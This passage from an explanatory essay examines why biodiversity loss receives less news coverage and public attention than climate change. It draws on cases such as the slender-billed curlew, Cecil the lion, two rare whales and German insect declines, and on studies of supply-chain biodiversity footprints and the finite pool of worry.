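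The 1.5°C limit is not especially easy to understand either. It refers to the long-term average rise in temperature since the late nineteenth century, so a single hotter year does not break it. When 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5°C, people could easily have thought that the world had already missed the target. The figure also sounds small to anyone used to the temperature changing much more between morning and afternoon. As with the birds in Texas, people need someone to tell them whether the number is good or bad.

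The limit on warming gives scientists and journalists a fixed point of comparison. They can report each year how close the world is to it and connect a new record to the same story. The Living Planet Index has a starting year but no agreed level that would mean governments have failed, and its past values change with each edition. White and colleagues' finding that people judge a number by what it is compared with suggests that lacking a fixed comparison could be a disadvantage.

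But their experiments did not compare reports with and without a number, and Legagneux and colleagues suggest the missing benchmark only as a possible explanation. Neither study shows that having a metric increases attention. A better test would give editors or readers the same wildlife story with and without a headline figure and a target, then see which version they printed, read or remembered.

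A stable number with a clear target would probably lead journalists to cover biodiversity more often, but it would be unlikely to close the gap with climate change coverage by itself. In 2019 IPBES had an unusually simple figure, a million species at risk, and most of Britain's national newspapers still put a royal baby on the front page instead.

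## Does it matter that species disappear without a noticeable event?

The IPBES estimate of a million threatened species made the news on a single day in May 2019, but the losses it describes don't happen on particular days. DW gave this as a reason for the gap in coverage, saying that nature's decline on its own is less dramatic than the floods and wildfires that come with global warming. The explanation seems to fit the difference between the two issues, because storms are usually easier to date than extinctions. It is harder to show that dated events make people pay attention.

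### The last slender-billed curlew

The slender-billed curlew was a wading bird that nested in north-western Siberia and Kazakhstan and migrated to the Mediterranean, the Middle East and North Africa. IUCN declared it extinct on 10 October 2025. The last confirmed sighting was more than thirty years earlier, on 25 February 1995, at Merja Zerga in Morocco, according to *Slender-billed Curlew Officially Declared Extinct* (2025), a press release from CMS, the UN treaty on migratory animals.

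Nobody at Merja Zerga could have known that the sighting would be the last. Five months earlier, an agreement covering the 30 countries in the bird's range had set out to protect the remaining curlews, then thought to number about 50. Four months after the sighting, governments concluded a new treaty on migratory waterbirds, AEWA, and made the curlew one of its priorities. The AEWA secretariat concedes in *Remembering the Slender-billed Curlew* (2025) that the treaty came too late for this species.

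Later reports made the date harder to establish. In May 1998 many birdwatchers identified a small curlew at Druridge Bay in north-east England as a young slender-billed curlew. Experts accepted the record after a long assessment and added the species to the official list of British birds, but later reversed the decision, according to Rare Bird Alert's *Slender billed Curlew Declared Extinct*. A possible sighting in Hungary in 2001 was never confirmed. Surveyors searched breeding, wintering and stopover sites for decades without finding any more.

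The last bird probably died unseen, in an unknown year and country. IUCN has good reason to wait before it declares a species extinct, because a mistake could end the protection of animals that are still alive. But because of the delay, journalists in October 2025 could report only IUCN's decision about a bird most of their readers had never heard of. They could not say for certain why the species had died out, although CMS considers hunting and habitat loss almost certain to have been major causes.

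An official listing can still attract attention for a while. *The IUCN Red List and newspaper coverage of threatened freshwater eel species* (Kaifu, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,387 articles about eels in four Japanese newspapers from 1992 to 2021. Articles about eel stocks and conservation peaked at 289 in 2014, the year IUCN classified the Japanese eel as Endangered. But the number was already unusually high in 2013, at 180, when Japan put the eel on its national list after a record low catch of young eels. The international listing therefore probably explains only part of the peak.

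The interest did not last, and most eel coverage was about food and trade. The European eel has been in a more severe category since 2008, yet Japanese newspapers rarely mentioned it. Grilled eel is a traditional dish in Japan, so the Japanese eel's listing was also news about food.

### Extinction debt

Habitat destruction can often be dated, but the extinctions it causes may come decades later. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. When loggers clear most of a forest, many species survive in the remaining patches, but in populations too small to last. Disease, a hard winter or inbreeding may then wipe them out one by one. Old trees can live for centuries after they stop producing seedlings that survive.

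A common rule of thumb allows a rough estimate of the debt. The number of species *S* in a habitat increases with its area *A* approximately as

S = cA^z

where *c* and *z* are constants estimated from surveys. If *z* is 0.25, a forest cut to a tenth of its area will eventually keep 0.1^0.25, or about 56 per cent, of its species. Suppose it had 100 species of bird, and half of the outstanding losses occur every 50 years. The forest will lose 22 species in the first 50 years and 11 in the next 50, out of 44 in the end. Yet a visitor who came just after the loggers left might still find almost all 100. The real number could be lower, since the rule is crude and replanting can save some of the birds.

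This delay makes it hard to connect an extinction with its cause. A news crew could film the felling, but there would be no extinction to report yet, and by the time a species disappeared, the felling would be long past. Climate change has long delays too, and the sea will go on rising for centuries after emissions stop. But some effects of warming, such as worse heatwaves, are already here.

### Do storms and fires make people worry about the climate?

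Within days or weeks of a heatwave or storm, climate scientists can now estimate how much climate change contributed to it. They use weather records and climate models to compare how often such an event happens today with how often it would happen without human emissions. If a heatwave that would have come once in 100 years now comes once in ten, climate change has made it ten times as likely. Journalists can report that figure while the heatwave is still news.

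But living through a disaster seems to change people's views on climate change less than one might expect. In *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, Visconti and Young (2024) used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Respondents chose one of five statements, ranging from denying that climate change was happening (1) to calling for immediate action (5). The researchers counted people as exposed if the federal government had declared a disaster in their county in the year before the survey, then compared changes in their answers with changes in the answers of people who had never been exposed.

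Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. Fires raised the average answer by 0.08 points on the five-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by the next measurement. It may also have been due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval (0.002 to 0.155) barely excluded zero and the study ran eight tests, covering four kinds of disaster at two points in time. If no disaster had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result.

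The study could also have missed real effects. It counted a whole county as exposed even if the fire burned only one corner, and people had time to forget before the survey. *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) measured people's concern repeatedly and did find an increase. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs*, a review of this research, describes mixed results. In one study, Australians and Americans who thought the day was warmer than usual were more concerned about climate change, but people who already worry about warming may also be more likely to think a day is warm.

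Politics also affects how people interpret bad weather. Visconti and Young cite a comparison of American communities after disasters, in which residents of Democratic areas were more likely to connect the disaster with climate change. Such events may therefore mainly remind people of what they already believe about the climate.

Even so, extreme weather could help explain the attention gap. A flood can fill the news for a week without changing anyone's opinion, so such events may keep climate change salient even if they hardly raise concern. Weather is unlikely to be the whole reason, however, because peaks in newspaper coverage of climate change also coincided with UN conferences.

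### Cecil the lion

Events involving wildlife do sometimes attract worldwide attention. In July 2015 Walter Palmer, an American dentist, killed a lion called Cecil beside Hwange National Park in Zimbabwe. Researchers from the University of Oxford had tracked the lion by satellite since 2009. To analyse the coverage of Cecil's death, members of the same team searched news and social media in 125 languages for items containing both "Cecil" and "lion" (Macdonald, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2016, *Cecil*).

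Before the killing, the search found about 15 news items a day. On 29 July it found 11,788, and from July to September it found 94,631. IPBES counted just over 20,000 articles about its 2019 report, according to DW. The two counts used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but one lion seems to have received several times as much coverage as the report.

Coverage peaked almost four weeks after Cecil died. News media had named Palmer on 27 July, and protesters gathered outside his dental practice the next day. That night the American television host Jimmy Kimmel condemned the hunt and asked viewers to support the Oxford team, but coverage was already rising steeply by then. Interest fell over about a month, with smaller peaks when another lion killed a safari guide and when Palmer returned to work.

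Cecil's death was not unusual. Hunters killed about 65 lions on the land around the park between 1999 and 2015, and 45 of them wore tracking devices. None of the other deaths attracted much attention, even though two other collared lions killed in 2015 also had nicknames. Macdonald and colleagues think Cecil's story stood out because it combined a majestic animal, an English name, a lingering death, an allegedly illegal hunt and a wealthy foreigner whom people could blame. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after the event, and it would be hard to use their list to predict which lion's death would next attract as much attention.

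The researchers concluded from the letters and emails they received that people were angrier about cruelty and trophy hunting than about the conservation of lions. The public had also given the Oxford team $1.06 million by late September. The team hoped that the "Cecil Moment" would become a "Cecil Movement", and it had an obvious interest in that outcome.

Laws changed much less than the attention to Cecil's death might suggest. Carpenter and Konisky (2017), in *The killing of Cecil the Lion as an impetus for policy change*, found a brief surge in internet searches but few major new policies in eight countries that import many lion trophies. France banned such imports in November 2015. In the United States, only New Jersey and Hawaii passed new laws, according to Popular Science's *Cecil the Lion’s infamous death didn’t actually do much*. Some governments had already been working on restrictions,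 so Cecil's death may only have sped them up.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition of a "focusing event", which Carpenter and Konisky use, helps to explain why extinctions so rarely make news in this way. A focusing event is sudden, uncommon and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The curlew's extinction was harmful and uncommon, but it was slow, it affected 30 countries, and specialists had suspected it for years before the public heard.

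### Two rare whales

Two American whales allow a closer comparison, because both are critically endangered but only one became a major news story. Reamer and Yeager (2025), in *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, examined newspaper coverage of the Rice's whale and compared it with earlier work on the North Atlantic right whale, which numbers about 370. The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, and scientists recognised it as a separate species in 2021, when only about 50 were left.

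They used the "issue-attention cycle", a theory from the American economist Anthony Downs. At first only specialists and the people most affected care about a problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution, realises what it would have to give up for one, and gradually loses interest. After that the problem gets only occasional attention.

Coverage of the right whale followed this pattern. Experts had worried about the species for decades, but intense coverage began only when at least 12 whales died in Canadian waters in the summer of 2017. Reporters soon focused on a dispute between conservationists and New England's lobster fishers, whose gear can entangle the whales. In December 2022 Congress blocked new rules for the lobster fishery until the end of 2028. Coverage declined as the dispute eased, although ships were still hitting whales.

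The discovery of the Rice's whale did not start such a cycle. A database search found only 35 different newspaper articles from 2021 to 2024 that mentioned the whale, including just one from 2022. Seven were about the discovery, and more than a third mentioned the whale only in passing, often in reports on oil and gas leases. Florida newspapers published 16 of the 35.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which people around the world followed, had already killed about a fifth of the whale's population, according to estimates cited in the coverage. But scientists still classified these animals as Bryde's whales, a more widespread kind, so nobody could report that the spill had killed a fifth of a species.

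Reamer and Yeager expect that it would take another spill, or a series of deaths followed by a fight over new rules, to start a cycle. The right whale's history supports this, but it is only one case. The Boston Globe led coverage of the right whale, and New England's lobster industry was powerful and well known. The Rice's whale might have received more attention with the same newspaper and opponents, even without a mass death. Finding a new species is also partly good news, so the comparison doesn't show how the public would have reacted to a sudden loss.

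### Insects and clean windscreens

The decline of insects became a big story without a dramatic death or a person to blame. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, weighed the flying insects caught in tent-shaped nets in 63 German protected areas. They estimated that over those 27 years the total weight had fallen by 76 per cent for the whole season and by 82 per cent for midsummer. *Insect Decline*, a later review, describes heavy media coverage, and in November 2018 The New York Times Magazine published "The Insect Apocalypse Is Here".

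The study had 96 combinations of place and year, an average of about one and a half years of trapping per protected area, so it relied heavily on comparing different places in different years. Critics questioned how such studies choose and analyse their data, and one study of American insects and their relatives found no overall decline. Still, the German result has held up fairly well. Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, used the same method in 21 German reserves in 2020 and 2021 and found that the insects had not recovered.

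Many people connected the study with their own experience of driving. They used to scrape dead insects off their windscreens after a summer journey, and now they seldom have to. This is weak evidence, since cars have changed shape and people drive on different roads, but it let people check a scientific claim against their own memories even if they couldn't name a single insect. The memory isn't tied to a date, though, and drivers who got their licences in 2015 may not have it at all, just as the youngest woman on the lapwing island didn't know what had been lost.

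Clean windscreens may have helped make the study famous, but that is only a guess. The 76 per cent figure was shocking enough by itself, especially because it came from nature reserves, where people expect insects to be safe.

### What gets wildlife into the news

An event with a specific date is neither necessary nor sufficient for wildlife to get attention. Dozens of lions besides Cecil died near Hwange on particular days without becoming famous, while insects attracted worldwide coverage after declining for decades. Attention also doesn't depend on how close a species is to extinction. If it did, there would have been far more articles about the Rice's whale, which is much closer to extinction than the lion, than about Cecil.

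The big stories had other advantages. Cecil's story had a culprit, the right whale's had two groups of people in open conflict, and the Japanese eel's involved a popular meal. The insect study reported a huge number and matched a memory many readers shared. These cases are a poor basis for a general rule, since researchers mostly studied them because they had become famous. The other lions are the most useful comparison, and they suggest that a death becomes news when it comes with a good story about people.

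Television can create interest in animals even when nothing has happened to them. *Natural history films raise species awareness* (Fernández‐Bellon and Kane, 2019) studied the BBC series Planet Earth II. For 41 per cent of the 113 species featured, visits to their Wikipedia pages reached a yearly peak around the broadcast. Of those species, 44 per cent still had more visits than expected six months later. But as with the desert rain frog, interest in the animals did not bring much interest in their decline. Only 6 per cent of the script concerned conservation, fewer than 1 per cent of tweets about the series mentioned it, and donations to two wildlife charities showed no clear response.

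Most wildlife events are not evidence of a wider decline, which is their biggest difference from extreme weather. A heatwave can be evidence of global warming, and scientists can estimate how much warming contributed to it. When Cecil the lion was killed, people argued about hunting, and his death was not evidence that lions were declining.

This difference only partly explains the timing of the coverage gap. Heatwaves and hurricanes were also in the news in the 1990s, when newspapers gave climate change and biodiversity loss similar space. Scientists began to estimate how much warming contributed to individual events in the early 2000s, after climate coverage had begun to exceed biodiversity coverage, so their work may have helped to widen the gap but can't have started it.

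### Lakes that stop freezing

People may also perceive a sudden event in a gradual trend if they see the data in a different form. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this with an invented town whose residents skate on the local lake. They showed each of 766 Americans one graph covering 1939 to 2019, with either the average winter temperature for each year or only whether the lake had frozen that year. They matched the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

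People who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had not seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a fairly modest main difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

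In a second experiment, 73 per cent of those who saw lake data thought there was a point of sudden change, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures, though neither set of graphs contained one. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model produced the same error. For each year, the model calculated how likely the data would be if one average temperature or freezing rate applied up to that year and another afterwards. Temperatures vary so much from winter to winter that the model attributed much of the slow warming to ordinary variation. In the yes-or-no lake data, a stretch of mostly frozen winters followed by mostly unfrozen ones looked more like a sudden switch.

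Part of the effect may come from the thought of losing the ice. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with labels for temperatures below and above 29°F, it made some difference if the trend was unclear, but little if the trend was obvious.

A third experiment used records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7. However, the researchers had picked the lakes with the strongest freezing trends and did not match the temperature trends to them as they had for the invented town. This may have made the lake graphs more striking. In all three experiments, people looked at a graph briefly and rated it at once, so the ratings measure only a first reaction, as in the experiments with bird and fish counts. They don't show whether people would notice a change they experienced one winter at a time.

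None of the experiments involved species. A species either exists or doesn't, but a yes-or-no graph of its existence would show no change until it went extinct. A lake, by contrast, can freeze in some winters and not others for decades before it stops freezing altogether. A graph of whether the slender-billed curlew still existed would have shown "yes" in 1994, when about 50 birds were left, just as it would have when the bird was common. After 1995, it would have shown "don't know" for thirty years.

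Local records would be more like the lake. A village could record each spring whether anyone had heard a cuckoo, and the graph might show many years of "yes", then a mixture, then mostly "no". Researchers could show people either that graph or a curve of falling cuckoo numbers, and compare how bad the decline seemed.

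## Does spreading responsibility over many causes weaken alarm?

The public may pay less attention to the decline of wild species because nobody in particular is to blame. Most declines have several causes, and the people involved include farmers, loggers, fishers, traders and shoppers in many countries. By contrast, protesters could blame one man, Walter Palmer, for shooting Cecil the lion, and they gathered outside his dental practice.

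"Fragmented responsibility" can mean that a problem has many causes, that many institutions share the duty to deal with it, or that individuals can't tell what to do about it. Climate change has all of these features to some degree, so they can explain why biodiversity loss causes less alarm only if biodiversity loss has them to a greater degree.

### Five direct causes

IPBES groups the direct causes of biodiversity loss, which it calls drivers, into five categories: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. Changes in land and sea use are mainly new farmland and more intensive farming. Direct exploitation covers fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade.

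Scientists study climate change more than the other drivers of biodiversity loss, so a count of papers would mostly show what interests them. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, avoided this bias by using only studies that compared at least two drivers. In work for the IPBES assessment, they screened 45,162 studies and found 163 suitable ones. They compared the drivers in pairs and gave each a score from 0 to 4 based on how its impact compared with that of the other four.

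Land and sea use came first, with direct exploitation so close behind that the data can't separate them. Pollution was third. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two, although Jaureguiberry and colleagues think climate change is probably the fastest-growing threat. The scores show which driver usually did more harm, but not what share of the total loss it caused. Nearly 30 per cent of the comparisons went against the overall ranking, and every driver came first in some studies.

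The order also depends on where researchers look and what they measure. At sea, direct exploitation came first and climate change second. Climate change ranked first as a cause of changes in which species live together, but last for changes in their populations. A journalist explaining why wildlife is declining will therefore have one answer for a fishing ground and another for a cattle pasture, but can explain global warming in every story as the result of "greenhouse gases, mainly from burning fossil fuels".

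### What Europeans blame

In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 94 per cent of respondents identified pollution of air, soil and water as a threat to biodiversity, according to CDE Almería. Man-made disasters such as oil spills and industrial accidents followed with 92 per cent. Converting land for farming or towns, the leading cause in the scientific ranking, came third with 90 per cent. This could suggest that people underestimate farming because a ploughed meadow is less dramatic than an oil spill.

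The figures are much too close to support that. In such a large survey, chance alone probably doesn't explain a four-point gap, but nearly everyone agreed that each of the three was a threat. Someone who thought land conversion ten times as harmful as oil spills could still have counted once in each total. Casadei gives an average of 90 per cent per country for pollution, which would put it level with land conversion. The categories also overlap, since an oil spill is a kind of pollution.

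The survey shows that most people accept several causes at once, and the same respondents overwhelmingly called nature essential. Believing that a problem has many causes evidently doesn't stop people from considering it serious. If fragmented responsibility affects public opinion, it is more likely to lower salience than concern.

### From a cup of coffee to a spider monkey

Geoffroy's spider monkey lives in Mexico and Central America, where coffee and cocoa plantations have replaced some of its forest. A coffee drinker in Chicago buys from a café, which buys from a roaster, which buys from an importer. Several more sales separate the importer from the farmer who cleared the trees.

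Nobody can follow every sack of beans, so Lenzen, Moran and colleagues (2012), in *International trade drives biodiversity threats in developing nations*, followed the money. They took the Red List's records of what threatens each species and assigned each threat to one or more industries. They then combined these with a table of payments between 15,909 industry sectors in 187 countries. In simplified form, the calculation is

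F = q(I − A)⁻¹y

where *y* is what the consumers of one country buy, *A* records what each industry must buy from the others to produce a dollar's worth of goods, and *q* is the number of species threats per dollar of each industry's output. *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The middle term adds up every step of the supply chain. If each dollar of goods took 50 cents of inputs, for example, a dollar of sales would require 50 cents of production one step back, 25 cents two steps back and so on, or two dollars of production in all. *F*, the country's "biodiversity footprint", is the number of species threats that result from its purchases.

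Leaving out threats from invasive species, Lenzen and colleagues attributed 30 per cent of threats to animal species worldwide to international trade. *Quantifying and categorising national extinction-risk footprints* (Irwin, Geschke and colleagues, 2022) accounted for the severity of each threat and found a figure of 29.5 per cent for birds, mammals and amphibians. The agreement is encouraging, but both teams used versions of the same trade database. In both studies, about 70 per cent of the threat comes from consumption in the country where the species lives, so distant consumers like the coffee drinker in Chicago are not the typical case.

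Each consumer's part is tiny. American consumption of farm and forest products accounts for 2.43 per cent of the human threat to another monkey, the red-faced spider monkey in Brazil, according to *Identifying species threat hotspots from global supply chains* (Moran and Kanemoto, 2017). If roughly 330 million Americans shared that responsibility equally, each would bear about one part in 14 billion of the threat. For the Nombre de Dios streamside frog of Honduras, the American share is 24 per cent, according to Irwin and colleagues, but tobacco, coffee and tea products account for only 3 per cent.

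Researchers also disagree about which countries are responsible. Irwin and colleagues found that foreign consumption accounted for 66 per cent of the extinction risk in Madagascar. *Trade induced extinction risk footprints by European financial institutions*, which uses trade data from 2019 where Irwin and colleagues used 2013, lists Madagascar among the countries where domestic consumption matters most. The change may be real or may come from the data, but a newspaper reader trying to decide whether to blame foreign or local consumers would get opposite answers. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how to divide the blame because, as Lenzen and colleagues point out, producers choose how to grow coffee but grow it to meet consumer demand.

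The damage is less scattered than the list of causes suggests. Moran and Kanemoto mapped where American consumption threatens species and found that the worst-affected 5 per cent of the sea area contained 60.7 per cent of the threatened marine habitats. On land, the worst 5 per cent accounted for 23.6 per cent of the impact. In some places only two or three consumer countries cause most of the pressure, and those countries could deal directly with the producers. But the maps probably overestimate the affected areas, because the trade data don't show which part of a country a product came from.

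Legagneux and colleagues suggest that newspapers neglect biodiversity partly because its decline has local causes that become a global problem only when added together. They cite Moran and Kanemoto in support, but Moran and Kanemoto's maps also show that global demand is a shared cause of many of these local losses. Newspapers could report on that demand much as they report on emissions.

Distance between consumers and the damage doesn't explain the gap in coverage very well either. Ball, Dales and colleagues (2025), in *Food impacts on species extinction risks*, estimate that imports cause 95 per cent of the extinction risk from food eaten in Britain, but only about 10 per cent in the United States. If people ignored biodiversity loss because their shopping harmed wildlife abroad, the gap should have been smaller in American newspapers than in British ones, but the trend was similar in both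 countries. This is a rough test, because the estimates cover only food and land vertebrates, and Americans also import timber, metals and clothes.

### Treaties and ministries

CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, covers more than 30,000 species, including Geoffroy's spider monkey. It regulates trade in the monkey itself but not in coffee grown where the monkey used to live. Lenzen and colleagues argue that governments should apply the same controls to both kinds of trade, because both can endanger the species.

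Other treaties cover migratory animals, waterbirds, wetlands and biodiversity as a whole. Jaureguiberry and colleagues also worry that governments set biodiversity and climate targets separately, because a policy that helps one can harm the other. A country that plants large areas of crops for fuel may reduce its emissions while destroying bird habitat.

Each government's power also ends at its border. Indonesia can regulate its own plantations but can't tell Europeans what to buy. Daniel Moran, one of the researchers behind the maps, told Norwegian SciTech News that the EU could direct research and environmental programmes towards the places in Southeast Asia that its consumers affect most. Moran and Kanemoto cite an estimate that, of about $6 billion spent on conservation each year, rich countries spend 90 per cent at home, but few of the worst-affected places are in those countries.

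Responsibility is also divided within governments. An environment ministry may have the job of protecting skylarks, but farm policy, which affects them much more, usually belongs to a ministry whose main task is food production. Budgets can divide it further. According to Casadei, the European Commission's proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 would abolish LIFE, a fund specifically for the environment, but reserve about 35 per cent of spending for environmental aims. Nature might get as much money as before, but fewer officials would have it as their main concern.

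Climate policy also involves energy, transport, farming and finance ministries. Its international institutions are somewhat simpler, with one main treaty that holds a summit every year, while the biodiversity treaty normally holds one every two years. Climate coverage often peaks during UN conferences, so an annual summit probably helps. But there is little reason to think that the number of ministries makes the public lose interest. Legagneux and colleagues suggest that climate change benefits from involving every major part of the economy, while people wrongly see biodiversity as a specialist subject. More journalists have a reason to write about a problem if it concerns the finance minister as well as the environment minister.

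### What can one person do?

Someone who worries about the climate has probably heard advice to fly less or insulate the house. The actions people can take to protect biodiversity are more varied, and their effects are harder to see. *Why Do (Or Don't) People Protect Nature?* (van Eeden, Possingham and colleagues, 2025) includes volunteering, wildlife-friendly gardening, campaigning and careful shopping among them. A gardener who plants flowers for bees may never know whether the local bee population grew.

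Few shoppers could guess how much the extinction risk from coffee depends on where it is grown. Ball and colleagues estimate that a kilogram from South America or sub-Saharan Africa adds about ten times as much risk as one from Southeast Asia, partly because Asian growers mostly plant robusta, which yields more per hectare. Manfred Lenzen told SINC, a Spanish science news agency, that even the most responsible consumers have trouble choosing products, and he proposed a simple traffic-light label.

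Julian Rode and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of national biodiversity strategies and action plans specified how to enable individuals to change their behaviour. The policies that did address individuals mostly offered information or resources and seldom tried to motivate them. This is good evidence that official plans neglect individual action, but not that this neglect makes the public less attentive. Governments can also run campaigns that their biodiversity strategies don't mention.

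Even people who know about biodiversity loss often don't act on it. *To change or not to change?* (2022) reports a survey of 270 people that identified six main psychological barriers to actions such as composting or buying plants for pollinators. The barriers varied with the action and with how distant the loss felt to people. The survey examined why aware people fail to act, so it can't show why others remain unaware.

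One fairly clear thing people in rich countries can do is eat less beef and lamb. Ball and colleagues estimated the extinctions that could be avoided if farmland returned to its natural state, then divided the result among the foods that land produces. On this measure, a typical kilogram of meat from cattle, sheep and goats adds about 340 times as much extinction risk as a kilogram of grain. For the same amount of protein, it adds about 100 times as much as beans and other legumes.

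Eating less beef also reduces greenhouse gas emissions, so the same action helps with both problems. People may just hear about the climate benefit more often. Van Eeden and colleagues worry that this could lead people and institutions to undervalue actions that protect species but do little for the climate. In that case, confusion about what to do would be partly a result of the attention gap rather than its cause.

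### Ninety producers

Billions of people cause emissions by driving, heating their homes and eating meat. The average person is responsible for about one eight-billionth of the total, hardly more than an American's share of the threat to the red-faced spider monkey. Individual responsibility is diluted in both cases.

Richard Heede's 2014 research, which underlies the Carbon Majors database, traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions from 1751 to 2010 to just 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. No comparable list covers all the causes of biodiversity loss. Campaigners can protest outside an oil company's head office, but the people who clear forests, overfish and release pests do not share one.

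But the short list depends on a decision about whom to count. Carbon Majors assigns the emissions from a litre of petrol mainly to the company that extracted the oil, not to the driver who burned it. Someone could shorten the list for biodiversity in the same way, by counting large meat packers and grain traders instead of farmers and shoppers. That list would be harder to calculate than the carbon one, because a tonne of beef, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, does more or less harm depending on where it comes from. It would also be less complete, because it would leave out trawlers and the cats that kill island birds.

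Heede published his figures more than ten years after newspaper coverage of the two problems diverged, so they can't have started the gap. But oil companies were well-known opponents of climate policy before then. *Circling the drain* names the fossil fuel industry as a sponsor of climate denial, though it attributes coverage of climate disasters to their increasingly vivid effects on people. Legagneux and colleagues suggest that sceptics helped keep climate change in the news because journalists reported their claims as the other side of a debate. If so, climate change got attention partly because people disputed whether humans were responsible at all. A visible dispute, like the one between conservationists and lobster fishers over the right whale, may attract more coverage than a clear answer about who is to blame.

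### The ozone layer

The depletion of the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, is often cited as an environmental problem that governments solved. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. Hundreds of millions of people used these products, but only a few chemical companies made the gases, and the largest was the American firm DuPont.

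People began to worry about the ozone layer when scientists told them that a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. The small number of CFC producers had not drawn attention to the problem, as the same companies had been making the chemicals for decades without much public interest in the ozone layer. People could also easily stop using spray cans, and many Americans did so before their government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the "ozone hole" soon became a familiar image.

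The concentration of the CFC industry mattered more for the solution than for the alarm. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production, which they could enforce by regulating a few factories instead of every household with a refrigerator. Manufacturers could already replace CFCs in most spray cans, and chemical companies developed substitutes for other uses, whereas farmers have no comparable substitute for land.

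The ozone case therefore gives some support to the idea that people pay more attention when they know what to do, but not to the idea that they need a short list of culprits. It is only one case, and the fear of cancer might have been enough to get people's attention even if they had no spray cans to give up.

### Who is responsible, and who notices

None of these studies isolates the effect of responsibility on salience. To do that, researchers would have to change who is to blame in a story while keeping the harm the same, then measure how many people read or remembered it. One version could blame a single named company for clearing a forest, and another could blame 5,000 small farms.

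In a 1968 experiment on shared responsibility, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Many who stayed in their rooms were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Sharing responsibility made the students less likely to act, but did not make them calm. The students could not avoid hearing the seizure, however, whereas most people can easily avoid reading about a forest in Honduras.

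## Do competition for attention, timing and lower stakes explain the gap instead?

Newspapers gave biodiversity and climate change similar space in the 1990s, so the later gap may have causes other than the nature of species loss. Other crises may have taken up people's attention, climate coverage may have displaced biodiversity coverage, or climate politics may have given journalists more to write about. People may also pay less attention to species loss because they expect it to harm them less than climate change will.

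### Room for more than one worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. Grüner, Soliev and Pirscher (2025), in *Multiple Challenges in Mind, Biodiversity out of Sight*, tested a similar idea for biodiversity. While Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine dominated the news, they reminded members of the German public of both, mostly with negative media content. People who got the reminders gave less priority to addressing biodiversity loss.

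The abstract of the published paper presents this as a finding, but a preprint of the study, *Multiple crises in mind, biodiversity out of sight?* (2024), describes the effect as small and "not statistically significant at any conventional level". Unless the final analysis came out differently, the experiment is very weak evidence that the reminders mattered. The personal importance people gave to biodiversity predicted their answers much better than the reminders did. The design may also have hidden a real effect, because Germans who got no reminder were still hearing about both crises every day.

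Researchers have tested the hypothesis more often for climate change, with Covid-19 as the new threat. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. The respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19. *Moral bandwidth and environmental concerns during a public health crisis* compares German survey answers from before and after Angela Merkel's national address on 18 March 2020. Concern about the climate and the environment did not fall, and may have risen slightly.

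Rinscheid and Koos's *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* reports the closest climate counterpart to the biodiversity experiment, a survey experiment with 5,438 people in Germany in 2022. The economic effects of the war in Ukraine did not make them less willing to act on the climate. Willingness to act differs from the priority people give a problem, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether other crises displace biodiversity more easily than climate change.

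Attention seems to be more limited than worry. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found that as Covid-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. A later paper, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses*, extends the research to three countries and combines self-reports with news and Twitter data. Limited attention could likewise explain the low salience of biodiversity loss among Europeans, who call nature essential but seldom think about its decline.

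But Covid-19 took attention away from climate change too. Other crises could explain the gap only if they displaced biodiversity more than they displaced climate change. *Prioritising Biodiversity in Times of Multiple Challenges* (Völker, Grüner and Soliev, 2026), a conference abstract, reports preliminary evidence that news of other crises crowds out biodiversity. The analysis covers 452,907 articles published between 2015 and 2025 by leading news outlets in Australia, Brazil, Germany, India, Nigeria and the United States. Biodiversity got the least coverage of the issues compared, while coverage of Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine peaked sharply.

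A peak in war coverage doesn't by itself show that editors dropped stories about wildlife. Völker and colleagues also describe the number of biodiversity articles as near zero throughout, even around the 2022 biodiversity summit, so a war or a pandemic had little coverage to displace.

### Has climate change taken the space?

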